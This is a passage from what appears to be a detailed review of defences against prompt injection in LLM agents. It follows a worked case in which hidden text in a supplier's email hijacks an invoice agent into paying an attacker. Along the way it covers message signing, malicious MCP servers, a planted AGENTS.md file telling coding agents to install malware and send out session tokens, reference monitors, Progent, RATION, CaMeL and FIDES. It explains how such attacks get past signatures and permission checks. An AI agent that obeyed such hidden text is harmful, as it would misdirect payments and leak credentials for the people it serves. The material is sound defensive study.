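Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about the policies. The first three are that permissions never grow from parent to child, that a resource denied at one step remains denied at every later step, and that the chain of prompts cannot exceed a fixed length. The fourth, which follows directly from the second, is that no later prompt can reach a resource the root denies. The proofs are short because an intersection never adds to the allowed set and a union never removes from the denied set. The results hold however persuasive the hostile text is, provided that the software applying the policies works and the keys are safe.

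Suppose the clerk's request gives the invoice agent a root policy that allows it to read mail, read the ledger and pay up to 5,000 euros per invoice, but denies changes to the ledger. If the hidden text contains an instruction to change Harlow's entry in the ledger, the software blocks the change, however many intermediate steps the attempt goes through.

If the hidden text instead leads the agent to pay 3,200 euros into the attacker's account, the agent derives a child prompt for that payment. Let π(P) be the set of actions that prompt P permits. By the theorem, π(child) is a subset of π(root). The attacker's payment is in π(root) because the root policy allows payments of this size to any account, so the theorem does not exclude it from π(child). The software checks the signature and the policy and allows the payment.

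The hash chain doesn't detect the attack either. The mail tool fetched Harlow's email in response to a properly signed call, so the chain records the email, including its hidden text, as a legitimate result. The chain would detect tampering if somebody later deleted the hidden text from the record.

Dividing the work more strictly helps only partly. If the agent reads mail in a step whose policy excludes payments, text in an email cannot trigger a payment from within that step. But the result goes back to a step that can make payments, and the theorems restrict only the permissions that pass down the chain, not the information that comes back up. A policy allowing payments only to accounts in the ledger would stop this attack, but somebody has to think of it and write it. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing their biggest limitation and concede that their methods do not "verify intent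 or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions."

### The test behind the 100% claim

Rajagopalan and Rao also report detecting 100% of attacks with no false positives, in six categories that they call exhaustive. They describe one representative attack per category, but do not say how many attempts they made, which models they used or how many harmless requests the false-positive figure is based on. They defer the full details until the paper is accepted. Without this information, readers cannot compare the 100% with the attack success rates that other researchers measure.

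The choice of attacks matters more than their number. In four of the six examples, the attacker wants passwords or credentials, which the policy forbids. In the other two, someone inserts a false entry into the conversation history, which the hash chain detects, or reuses an old prompt, which the sequence number detects. None of the six involves an attacker who wants something the policy allows, as the attacker in the Harlow case does.

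An attacker can get a prompt past Rajagopalan and Rao's signature check without forging a signature, because the agent signs every prompt it derives, whether or not hostile text influenced it. They credit the check with stopping plain injection on the ground that an attacker cannot forge a signature. But when the software blocks one of the example attacks, it can do so because the policy denies the resource.

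One optional component, which the design classes as advisory, does evaluate meaning. It can use a language model to score how far an operation has drifted from the user's original request. In the Harlow case there would be little drift to detect, because the clerk asked the agent to pay the morning's invoices and the agent is paying one.

### Signing messages between six agents

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a hijacked agent can mislead the rest. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how much message signing helps. Their six-agent system for analysing financial documents had an orchestrator that assigned the work and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance checks and output. They tested 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, revising texts that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as successful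 if the agent did something outside its permitted role.

The success rate reported for each kind of attack is the highest of the three measured on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

In the signing defence, each message between agents carries a signature and a provenance record that names the sender, the task and earlier contributors. Agents set aside unsigned messages.

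| Route of the attack | Instructions in system prompts only | With signed messages |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% |
| Tool results | 43% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% |
| Manipulating the orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 18% |

The two unchanged rows are expected given the design, and newer models would not change that, because signatures between agents do not affect what a user types or what a tool returns. Tool results had the highest success rate in the study, and the Harlow email also reaches the invoice agent through a tool result.

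The fall from 31% to 2.8% is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy define "response poisoning" as a compromised agent putting instructions into its own output, and they say signing prevents it because injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature. But the attacker in the study controls only content that agents read, so any compromised agent is one that hostile text has misled. That agent is still a genuine sender with a valid key, and the system would sign its output as usual.

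The arithmetic gives another reason to doubt the drop from 31% to 2.8%. The 31% is the average success rate of four kinds of attack (36%, 28%, 34% and 26%). If the average after signing is 2.8%, the four new rates add up to 11.2%. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents three of the four attacks. The fourth, in which an agent floods another with long messages, succeeded 28% of the time before signing. Even if the other three rates fell to zero, this one would have had to drop to 11.2% or less, and Paul and Nandy give no reason why signing would reduce it at all.

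The test may have delivered the hostile messages from outside, without valid signatures. If so, it measured protection against forgery, and a large drop would be unsurprising. Alternatively, the provenance records may have helped the receiving agents discount doubtful content. Paul and Nandy do not report enough detail to decide between these explanations. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence because it separated tampering in transit from corruption before signing. Signing fully protected only against the tampering.

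Other designs assume that a hijacked component will sign bad messages. *CONTINUITY* (2026) assumes an attacker can get a faulty component to sign an invalid message with its own key, and requires a separate verifier to approve the whole chain before anything takes effect. In a test described in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), a compromised reviewing agent bypassed genuine review, but signed tokens, each valid for one task and one use, together with an independent policy check, still prevented the unauthorised action. The misled reviewer could not defeat the policy check because the check did not rely on the reviewer's judgement.

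### Tools that were malicious from the start

Hashes can also protect the tools an agent uses. A company examines a tool, records a hash of its code and description, and blocks the tool if the hash changes. This works well against a publisher who adds something harmful to a safe tool after it has gained users. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports such a case, found by Koi Security. Starting with version 1.0.16, an MCP mail server downloaded about 1,500 times a week copied every email that passed through it. A company that had recorded the hash of an earlier version would have noticed the update.

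Change detection needs a clean version to compare with. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, and that 82% of the MCP servers it flagged were malicious in the first version it observed. For those servers, checking against a hash of that first version would show only whether the malicious code had changed.

Like Ox Security's figure for tool poisoning, the 82% covers only flagged servers. Some of them may have had clean versions before Ox Security first observed them. Even so, a company that encounters one of these servers for the first time, like Ox Security, has no earlier version to compare it with.

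A publisher's signature would not prove that code is safe, since a malicious publisher can sign his own code. It would at least tie the code to someone, but Ox Security could find an owner of the source code for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code. 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer cannot check which code is running. The customer can fingerprint the tool's description, but the publisher can change the program behind it without changing the description.

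### Forgery and audit

According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication, and agents often identify each other by the conversation and their stated roles. An attacker who can write to the channel between agents can therefore pose as any of them. Signatures prevent this, and Paul and Nandy measured an overhead of only three milliseconds per message.

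An attacker can also alter the model's answer before it reaches the agent. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, 2026) examines agents whose traffic passes through a relay, an intermediary service that the user has authorised to handle it. The relay can read the model's answers in plain text and rewrite them, for instance by replacing the correct account number in a payment request. Training the model cannot prevent this, because the change happens after the model has answered. Luo proposes that the model's provider sign the parts of each answer that determine actions, and that software on the user's side check the signatures before the agent acts. The relay could then no longer change those parts without detection, but if the model itself chose the wrong account, the provider would sign that too.

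Signatures are also useful after an attack. Aviv and colleagues describe how the mandates and receipts in AP2 serve as evidence in disputes. An agent's log can serve as evidence too if the software signs each entry or links the entries in a hash chain. Sambrook and Sovio used ordinary logging in their prototype and recommend adding such protection before real use. A chain of plain hashes is not quite enough, because an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash. The company needs signatures made with a key the intruder doesn't have, or a copy of the latest hash on a machine the intruder can't reach.

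With a log like this, the company could reconstruct the payment to the false Harlow account. It would find an email with a valid signature from Harlow's server, the ledger entry with the correct account number, and a signed payment request from the agent with the attacker's number. The company could then rule out a forged email and investigate Harlow's mailbox and the origin of the hidden text. The log has to include everything the model read, because a record of the payment alone would show only a valid request from an authorised agent.

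## What identity and permission checks can decide

The payment software sent Harlow's money to the attacker because it identified the invoice agent (authentication) and confirmed that the agent had permission to pay (authorisation). The company in the example checks very little before a payment, and stricter checks would have stopped this theft. They would not stop every hijack, because some hijacked agents make exactly the requests that an uncompromised agent would make.

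### How an agent gets its permissions

The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it somebody's password, or to run it on an employee's computer under that employee's account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes both habits as common and warns against them. If the invoice agent logs in as the clerk, the bank cannot tell which of them made a payment, and the agent can do everything the clerk can.

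The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, as companies already do for other running programs, which engineers call workloads. SPIFFE, a widely used standard for this, works without a stored password. A service on the machine inspects the running program, for example to see which account started it, and issues it a short-lived certificate containing the program's name. The agent's software uses the certificate to prove to other systems that it is the invoice agent.

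An identity carries no permissions by itself. Companies usually delegate those through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. For the invoice agent, it might work as follows:

1. The clerk logs in to the company's authorisation server and agrees that the agent may use the payment service for her.
2. The server issues an access token, a record with an expiry time and a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as `ledger.read` or `payments.create`. The token can name both the clerk and the agent, so that the log shows who acted for whom.
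3. The agent's software attaches the token to each payment request.
4. The payment service checks that the token is genuine, current and valid for payments, and then pays.

Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it. Newer extensions make a stolen copy useless by tying the token to a key that the agent's software holds. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse. However, the attacker in the Harlow case never needs the token.

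Scopes are also coarse. `payments.create` covers payments to any account, including a thief's. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to a single payment of 3,200 euros to one account. The benefit depends on who supplies the account number. If the agent requests the token after reading Harlow's email, the model supplies the number, and the server issues a valid token for paying the attacker.

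### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents inside companies and public agencies. The project would cover how systems identify agents, grant them rights, link them to the users they act for and log what they do. It would also track where prompts and input data came from, so that decisions about an agent's actions could take this into account. Its initial scope excluded agents from untrusted outside sources.

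The paper treats prompt injection as an open problem. The last of its six groups of questions to the public covers what helps to prevent direct and indirect injection, and what limits the impact once an injection has happened. Booth and colleagues also ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, an authorisation question that is just as relevant here.

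The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with ten principles. Biometric Update reports that they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the principles together. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet fully meet all ten. A practice guide with worked examples is to follow.

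Biometric Update describes prompt injection in this context as untrusted input that tricks an agent into expanding its access. Minimal, revocable access is a good defense against that. But the Harlow email does not expand the agent's access, because the agent could already pay any account.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the customers' billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

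The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, and the compiler had it. The compiler had authority from two parties and no way to specify which party's authority it was using for each write.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Narisetty and colleagues define as an unforgeable token that both designates an object and carries the rights to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name. He could not give it one for the billing file because he did not have one. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output.

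This works because a programmer decided in advance which capability serves which purpose. The line of code that writes debugging output always uses the capability the user supplied. In an LLM agent, the model makes that choice while it runs, after reading text that may come from an attacker. Suppose the clerk gives the invoice agent one capability for making payments and another for sending mail. Harlow's email cannot add a third, but it can influence which of the two the model uses, when, and with what account number. David C's phrase for an LLM, an "inherently confusable deputy", fits because the confusion now occurs in the program that uses the permissions instead of in the permission system.

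The Harlow attack fails if each capability is narrowed to the payment of a single order and software takes the recipient and the amount from the ledger, because the model then has no account number to fill in. But the model still decides which orders to pay. If the company is withholding payment for a damaged delivery and the agent holds a capability for that order, hostile text may cause it to pay.

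### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

A case from October 2026 shows a confused deputy on a developer's computer. Coding agents look for files called AGENTS.md, where a project's developers leave instructions for them. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for agents to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a service.

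Forever Security, the only source for this incident, says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company could not establish how the file got there but assumes a browser saved it from a compromised website. It says it reproduced the attack in its own tests with both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The file permissions worked as intended in this attack. A browser is allowed to save files to the Downloads folder, and an agent running under the user's account can read any file the user can. Forever Security argues that the agents' makers have no bug to patch, because the agents are designed to follow such files.

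A separate identity for the agent would have helped here if the company had given it access to the project's folder but not to Downloads. Forever Security similarly advises never starting an agent in Downloads. But the same hostile file could arrive inside a project that the developer copies from the internet, and the agent has to read the project to do its work. In that case, a rule about which files the agent may read would not keep the attack out while letting the agent do its job.

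### Two runs with the same requests

Software that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect is called a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues recall the three requirements that James Anderson set for one in 1972. The system must invoke it for every access, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. Suppose the company builds a monitor that meets all three and places it between the invoice agent and its tools. There is still a limit to what it can do, and the argument for that limit has three premises:

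1. The monitor's verdict depends only on what it sees, which is the agent's requests so far and any records it consults.
2. If it sees the same thing in two runs, it gives the same verdict in both.
3. For some run that the user wants, there is a hijacked run in which the monitor sees the same thing.

The monitor therefore either allows both of these runs or blocks both. Let *v*(*r*) be all the information the monitor receives about run *r*, and let *M* be the rule it uses to turn that information into a verdict. If *v*(wanted) = *v*(hijacked), then *M*(*v*(wanted)) = *M*(*v*(hijacked)). A monitor that sometimes decides at random still allows both runs with the same probability.

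The first two premises describe what a monitor is, so the argument depends on the third. In the damaged-delivery example, suppose the only record of the dispute is an email from the warehouse. The clerk asks the agent to pay whatever is due and not in dispute. If there is no dispute, the agent requests a payment of 3,200 euros for Harlow's order. If the agent reads the warehouse's complaint but hidden text in Harlow's invoice causes it to disregard the complaint, it makes the same request. The monitor finds the same open order in the ledger in both cases, so it cannot approve the payment in the first and refuse it in the second.

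Fred Schneider worked out the general limits of such monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The monitors he studied watch a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one, based only on that run's steps so far. They can therefore enforce only policies whose every violation happens at a definite point in a run and can't be undone by later steps. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties. An example is "Never pay more than 5,000 euros per invoice". The monitors can't enforce "Answer the clerk eventually", because it is never too late in the run to answer.

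"The email must not influence which account the agent pays" is not a safety property either, because checking it requires knowing what the agent would have done in another run with a different email. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that has the same effect, such as never paying an account number that came from an email. This requires tracking the origin of data through the system. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such tracking is hard to add afterwards, because a monitor with access only to tool calls cannot observe how the model carried untrusted text into an argument.

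### What finer rules remove

One objection is that the third premise describes a badly informed monitor. If the company records disputes in the ledger, the monitor can tell the two mornings apart and block the payment on the second. This objection holds for that pair of runs and many others. Each rule below compares the agent's requests with something the attacker cannot write to.

| Rule | Hijacks it stops | Hijacks that remain |
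|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts listed in the ledger | Payment to the attacker's account | Payment of the wrong amount to a real supplier |
| Pay only the amount of an open order, and only once | Inflated or repeated payments | Payment of a disputed order, if the ledger does not show the dispute |
| Send mail only to the clerk and to suppliers' listed addresses | Bank details sent to a stranger | Bank details sent to the intruder in Harlow's mailbox |
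| Never put one supplier's account number in mail to another | Account numbers copied into mail to that intruder | Other confidential facts, such as a competitor's prices |
| During invoice work, allow only the tools that it requires | Misuse of unrelated tools | Misuse of mail and payments that the other rules allow |

The ledger rule on its own stops the original attack, whatever the hidden text contains and however many times the attacker tries. That is better protection than training has achieved so far. The rule also delays payment to a supplier who really has changed banks until somebody updates the ledger, but a careful accounts department would want that delay anyway.

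It also moves the attack to the clerk. The agent can write to her, so hostile text may lead it to report that Harlow has a new account and ask her to update the ledger. No rule in the table stops that message, because an agent that had not been attacked would send the same one if Harlow really changed banks. Narisetty and colleagues make the general point that checks on actions do not stop an injection that produces misleading text. If the clerk believes the message and edits the ledger, the next payment to the attacker satisfies every rule.

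The argument shows that no monitor can distinguish every hijack from ordinary work, and that which ones it can distinguish depends on the information it receives. This does not prove that permission checks are weak. The invoice agent's task hardly changes from day to day, so an engineer can write rules until the remaining hijacks are mostly early payments to real suppliers, leaked business information and misleading messages. Rules are much harder to write for an assistant that books travel in the morning and edits code in the afternoon, because what counts as a normal request changes with every task.

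### Progent and its retests

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), handles changing tasks by having a language model write the rules. The model reads the user's request and lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the list. The model may also revise the rules during the task, based on what the tools return. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

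Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently in June 2026. They ran the agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote the rules. They covered three of AgentDojo's four areas, with eight user tasks in each, and repeated the study three times. With Progent, average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%.

They then used an adaptive attack on the model that writes Progent's rules. It presented the malicious action as a harmless, already approved step so that the model would permit it. The average success rate was 2.6%, lower than for the ordinary attack. They suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to carry out the action. In the banking tasks, which are most like invoice work, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. They describe this rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than both standard deviations they report.

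Under the ordinary attack, Progent's protection reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%. The loss is clearest in the office tasks, such as reading a calendar, where completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5% even though no attack had succeeded without Progent. Completion did not fall on the banking tasks. Progent also required about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

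Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that a single hand-written attack on a weak model is not strong evidence of robustness. They also build security tools on the same principle as Progent. Most importantly, they did not test an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the rules allow, which should get through if the same-requests argument is right.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) retested Progent with stronger models on four sets of tasks. ASB, like AgentDojo, is an older test set. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must plan from what it finds along the way. DTap covers 14 fields of work, and an automated attacker writes its injections instead of filling in templates.

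| Retest of Progent | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Tasks completed under attack, without it | Tasks completed under attack, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Du and colleagues, AgentDojo | 62.5% | 7.1% | 58.2% | 64.3% |
| Du and colleagues, ASB | 46.8% | 0.7% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Du and colleagues, AgentDyn | 53.7% | 2.2% | 55.1% | 4.1% |
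| Du and colleagues, DTap | 38.7% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 63.4% |

On the two older test sets, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the work done. On AgentDyn, it stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked nearly all the wanted work, and on DTap it let most of both through. A monitor that could not tell wanted runs from hijacked ones would behave like this, but so would one with badly written rules. At least some of the failure must have come from the rules, because a different monitor did far better on the same tasks.

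### Risk that builds up over a run

Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, built that monitor, RATION, for what they call quantitative risk-based access control. They start from the fact that a run can do harm even when the policy permits each of its actions. Hostile text in a log file might lead an agent to restart a service over and over until nobody can use it. If the agent has permission to restart the service, checking each restart separately never reveals a violation.

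RATION draws its rules from the user's request and from past runs of similar tasks. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts explicit constraints from the request, such as a named recipient, a maximum amount per transfer or a maximum number of emails. The same model assigns the request to a task category. From past runs in that category, RATION takes a list of permitted tools and three thresholds, for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of those runs. During the task, ordinary software does the counting and checking.

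The software blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses an unlisted tool. When a call would cross a threshold, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. This rule is more lenient because about one ordinary run in twenty would exceed each threshold, but it also lets a hijacked agent through if it persists.

On DTap, attack success fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. On the other three test sets, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The past runs came from other tasks in the same test sets, so they resembled the tasks under test more closely than a company's records might.

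Du and colleagues also switched the controls on one after another, which shows where the protection came from.

| Controls switched on | Attack success, DTap telecoms tasks | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also explicit limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also the thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

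Most of the improvement came from explicit limits on single actions, which are more detailed versions of ordinary permission rules. Running totals helped considerably on AgentDyn but less on the telecoms tasks, where the thresholds from past runs stopped no additional attacks.

Du and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the telecoms tasks. A hand-written attack succeeded 0.6% of the time, though it also did poorly against an unprotected agent. Two automated attacks succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the fixed attacks. The successful attacks mostly exploited the tool descriptions, and RATION's design depends on these descriptions being trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the success rate of both automated attacks to 1.2%. A company that connects its agent to outside MCP servers can't assume the descriptions are trustworthy,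 but it can keep approved copies of them.

RATION's running totals would catch a hijacked invoice agent that made forty payments on a morning when it usually makes ten, but they would not catch the Harlow payment. That attack replaces one account number in a call the agent was going to make anyway, so every count stays the same. The explicit constraints would not catch it either, because RATION takes them from the user's request. The clerk asked only for the morning's invoices, without naming an account, so the rule that stops this theft has to come from the ledger.

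## Keeping untrusted text out of the agent's planning

The controls described so far apply to agents in which the same model reads hostile text and chooses the next action. Several research groups accept that no model will reliably ignore instructions in what it reads, so they build agents in which the planning model never reads untrusted text. The Harlow email cannot influence a planner that never sees it. This design is the best argument against the view that nobody can prevent prompt injection. It is meant to give an agent the kind of protection that a parameterised query gives a database, because software fixes the structure of the task before any hostile input arrives.

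### Integrity levels and labels

The idea dates to 1977, when K. J. Biba published a model for protecting data against improper modification, in which every program and piece of data has an integrity level. Narisetty and colleagues apply its two rules to agents. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and a program may not write to anything above its level. Suppose there are two levels, trusted and untrusted, and the invoice agent starts as trusted. When it reads Harlow's email, it drops to untrusted. From then on it may not write to the company's bank account, which is trusted.

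Information-flow control applies the same principle to individual values. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and computes the label of anything derived from it. A text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. Labels can also list who may read the data, so a text based on two documents may go only to people allowed to read both. Software cannot tell which parts of a model's context led to its answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read.

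Reader lists protect information that the permission rules do not cover. A rule against mailing one supplier's account number to another does not protect a competitor's prices. With labels, any message the model writes after reading those prices carries the competitor's reader list, however the model words it, so the software will not send it to Harlow.

The strictest property in this field is noninterference, which means that untrusted input does not change trusted output. Write *A*(*u*, *x*) for the part of an agent's behaviour that the company wants to protect, given the user's request *u* and untrusted content *x*. Noninterference requires, for every *x* and *x′*:

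`A(u, x) = A(u, x′)`

The invoice agent cannot satisfy noninterference in everything it does, because the amount it pays should depend on the invoice. The company could still require it for some decisions, such as which tools the agent uses. A monitor that watches a single run cannot check noninterference, but a designer can guarantee it by keeping *x* out of the computation of *A*.

### What labels add to a permission check

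A monitor that sees only the agent's requests has to treat two runs alike if their requests are the same. Suppose the clerk types a new account number for Harlow into her instructions to the agent one morning, and on another morning the same number arrives in an email. The agent makes the same payment request both times, but the number is labeled trusted in the first run and untrusted in the second. A monitor that also sees these labels can allow the first payment and block the second.

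Labels record origin, however, and an honest email has the same origin as a hostile one. If the agent has to read the email before it decides whether to pay, the labels are the same in the intended run and the hijacked run, so the monitor must again allow both or block both. Costa and colleagues blocked both by adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent. This stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo, but the agent could complete fewer than half as many banking tasks. It became untrusted as soon as it read anything from outside, as Biba's rules require.

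### Two models with different jobs

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software passes data between them and shows the privileged model only the names of variables, not their contents.

Costa and colleagues work through a request to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague:

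1. The privileged model requests the emails. Software fetches them and stores them in a variable.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary, which the software stores in a second variable.
3. The privileged model requests a message to the colleague with the second variable as its text. Software fills in the contents and sends it.

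An instruction hidden in one of the emails can spoil the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or trigger another message, because the model that makes those choices has read only the user's request.

The pattern protects the plan, but not the values that pass through it. If the privileged model asks the quarantined model for the amount and the account number in Harlow's email and uses both in a payment, the money still goes to the attacker, even though the plan is the one the clerk wanted.

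### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues addressed this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a piece of conventional software that executes the plan and records the origin of every value. With CaMeL, the invoice agent might work as follows:

1. The clerk asks the agent to pay the morning's invoices. The privileged model reads her request and the tool descriptions and writes a program, before anything has opened Harlow's email. Simplified, it might be:

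```
for email in read_mail("today"):
    order, amount = extract(email, "order number, amount due")
    entry = look_up(order)
    pay(amount, entry.account)
```

2. The interpreter fetches the mail and tags each email with its origin.
3. For the `extract` line, the quarantined model reads Harlow's email, including the hidden text. It has to return an order number and an amount in a fixed format, and the interpreter tags both as coming from the email.
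4. The interpreter looks up the order in the ledger. It tags the account number as a ledger value that an email value selected.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's policy for `pay`. Suppose the policy requires an account number from the ledger, and accepts an amount from an email up to 5,000 euros. The payment satisfies both conditions, and 3,200 euros go to Harlow's real account.

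No step in this program would use the attacker's account number. If the privileged model had written the program to also take the account number from the email, the interpreter would identify the number's origin from its tag and block the payment.

| Part of the payment | Origin | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of tools | The clerk's request | Nothing |
| Order number | Harlow's email | Substitute another order |
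| Amount | Harlow's email | Change it, within the limit |
| Account number | The ledger entry for that order | Select another real supplier's account |

Whoever writes the policy must be careful. A rule that no part of a payment may depend on an email would block every payment here, because the order number used to select the ledger entry comes from the email.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it is meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports similar results from an independent test of CaMeL on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it completed 76.3% of tasks without an attack and 74.9% under attack. Attacks succeeded in 1.1% of cases, or about seven of AgentDojo's 629, compared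 with 17.0% for an undefended agent. Some of the seven may have been miscounted. When Costa and colleagues checked their own results by hand, they found that AgentDojo had counted attacks as successful even though the policy had blocked the harmful call or only some wording had changed.

### FIDES and the design patterns

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both CaMeL and FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, as versions of the dual-model pattern. CaMeL's privileged model writes a whole program in advance, whereas the FIDES planner works step by step and can see more, because it reads whatever is trusted, such as a list of open orders. Software hides a tool result behind a variable only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted.

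FIDES policies can also depend on how much information a value carries. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, too little for a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the planner read the answer even if the quarantined model based it on untrusted text.

This helps with the disputed delivery, where hidden text in Harlow's invoice caused the agent to disregard the warehouse's complaint. A FIDES planner could have the quarantined model read only the warehouse's emails and answer whether they contain a complaint about the order. The quarantined model would not see Harlow's text, so that text could not suppress the complaint. Mail signatures are useful here because the company has to know which emails really came from the warehouse.

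The results below are for GPT-4o, which is now an old model, on tasks without an attack.

| AgentDojo tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels and policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

After removing the misjudged cases, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies and none against either agent with policies. Averaged across the four areas, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Part of this loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. These tests did not include the yes-or-no answers,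 so they do not show how many more tasks FIDES could complete with them.

Hiding text from a planner can also make it guess. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o could not see the transactions' descriptions, so it judged one suspicious by its size alone and changed the password, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

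*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, is a catalogue of designs for developers. It includes the dual-model pattern, the CaMeL approach of writing a program first, and some simpler designs. In the most restrictive one, the model picks an action from a fixed menu and never reads the result. In another, a separate copy of the model reads each document, so hostile text in one document cannot affect how the agent reads the others. These simpler designs may be enough for a company whose agent has one narrow job.

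### The exact guarantee

CaMeL provides two guarantees if the user's request contains no hostile text, the initial labels are right and the interpreter has no bugs. Untrusted text cannot add a tool call that the program does not contain, and it cannot get a value into a call if the policy forbids that value's recorded origin. Both guarantees hold no matter how persuasive the text is or how often the attacker sends it.

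Hostile text can still change the content of values that the policy permits. If the program branches on such a value, the text can also determine which planned steps run.

### False values and false summaries

The Harlow email could lead the quarantined model to return 4,900 euros as the amount instead of 3,200. That value is in the right format, under the limit and from an origin the policy accepts, so the company would overpay Harlow by 1,700 euros. The hidden text could also substitute another supplier's order number and trigger an early payment to that supplier. Like a signature, an origin tag shows where a value came from but not whether it is true. The company can prevent the overpayment by comparing the amount with the order in the ledger, but that is an ordinary permission rule that would work without CaMeL.

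Summaries are harder to check. If the clerk asks the agent what is in the morning's mail, the hidden text can lead the quarantined model to write that Harlow has changed banks, the same false message that the permission rules could not stop. This can happen even when the agent carries out its plan perfectly. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could also produce an empty summary. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks in which the only output is misleading text.

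For the invoice agent, the separation still makes this trick harder. If the clerk only asks for payments, the program has no step that summarises the mail, so the false message never reaches her. An ordinary agent could have passed the message on to her without being asked.

### Side channels

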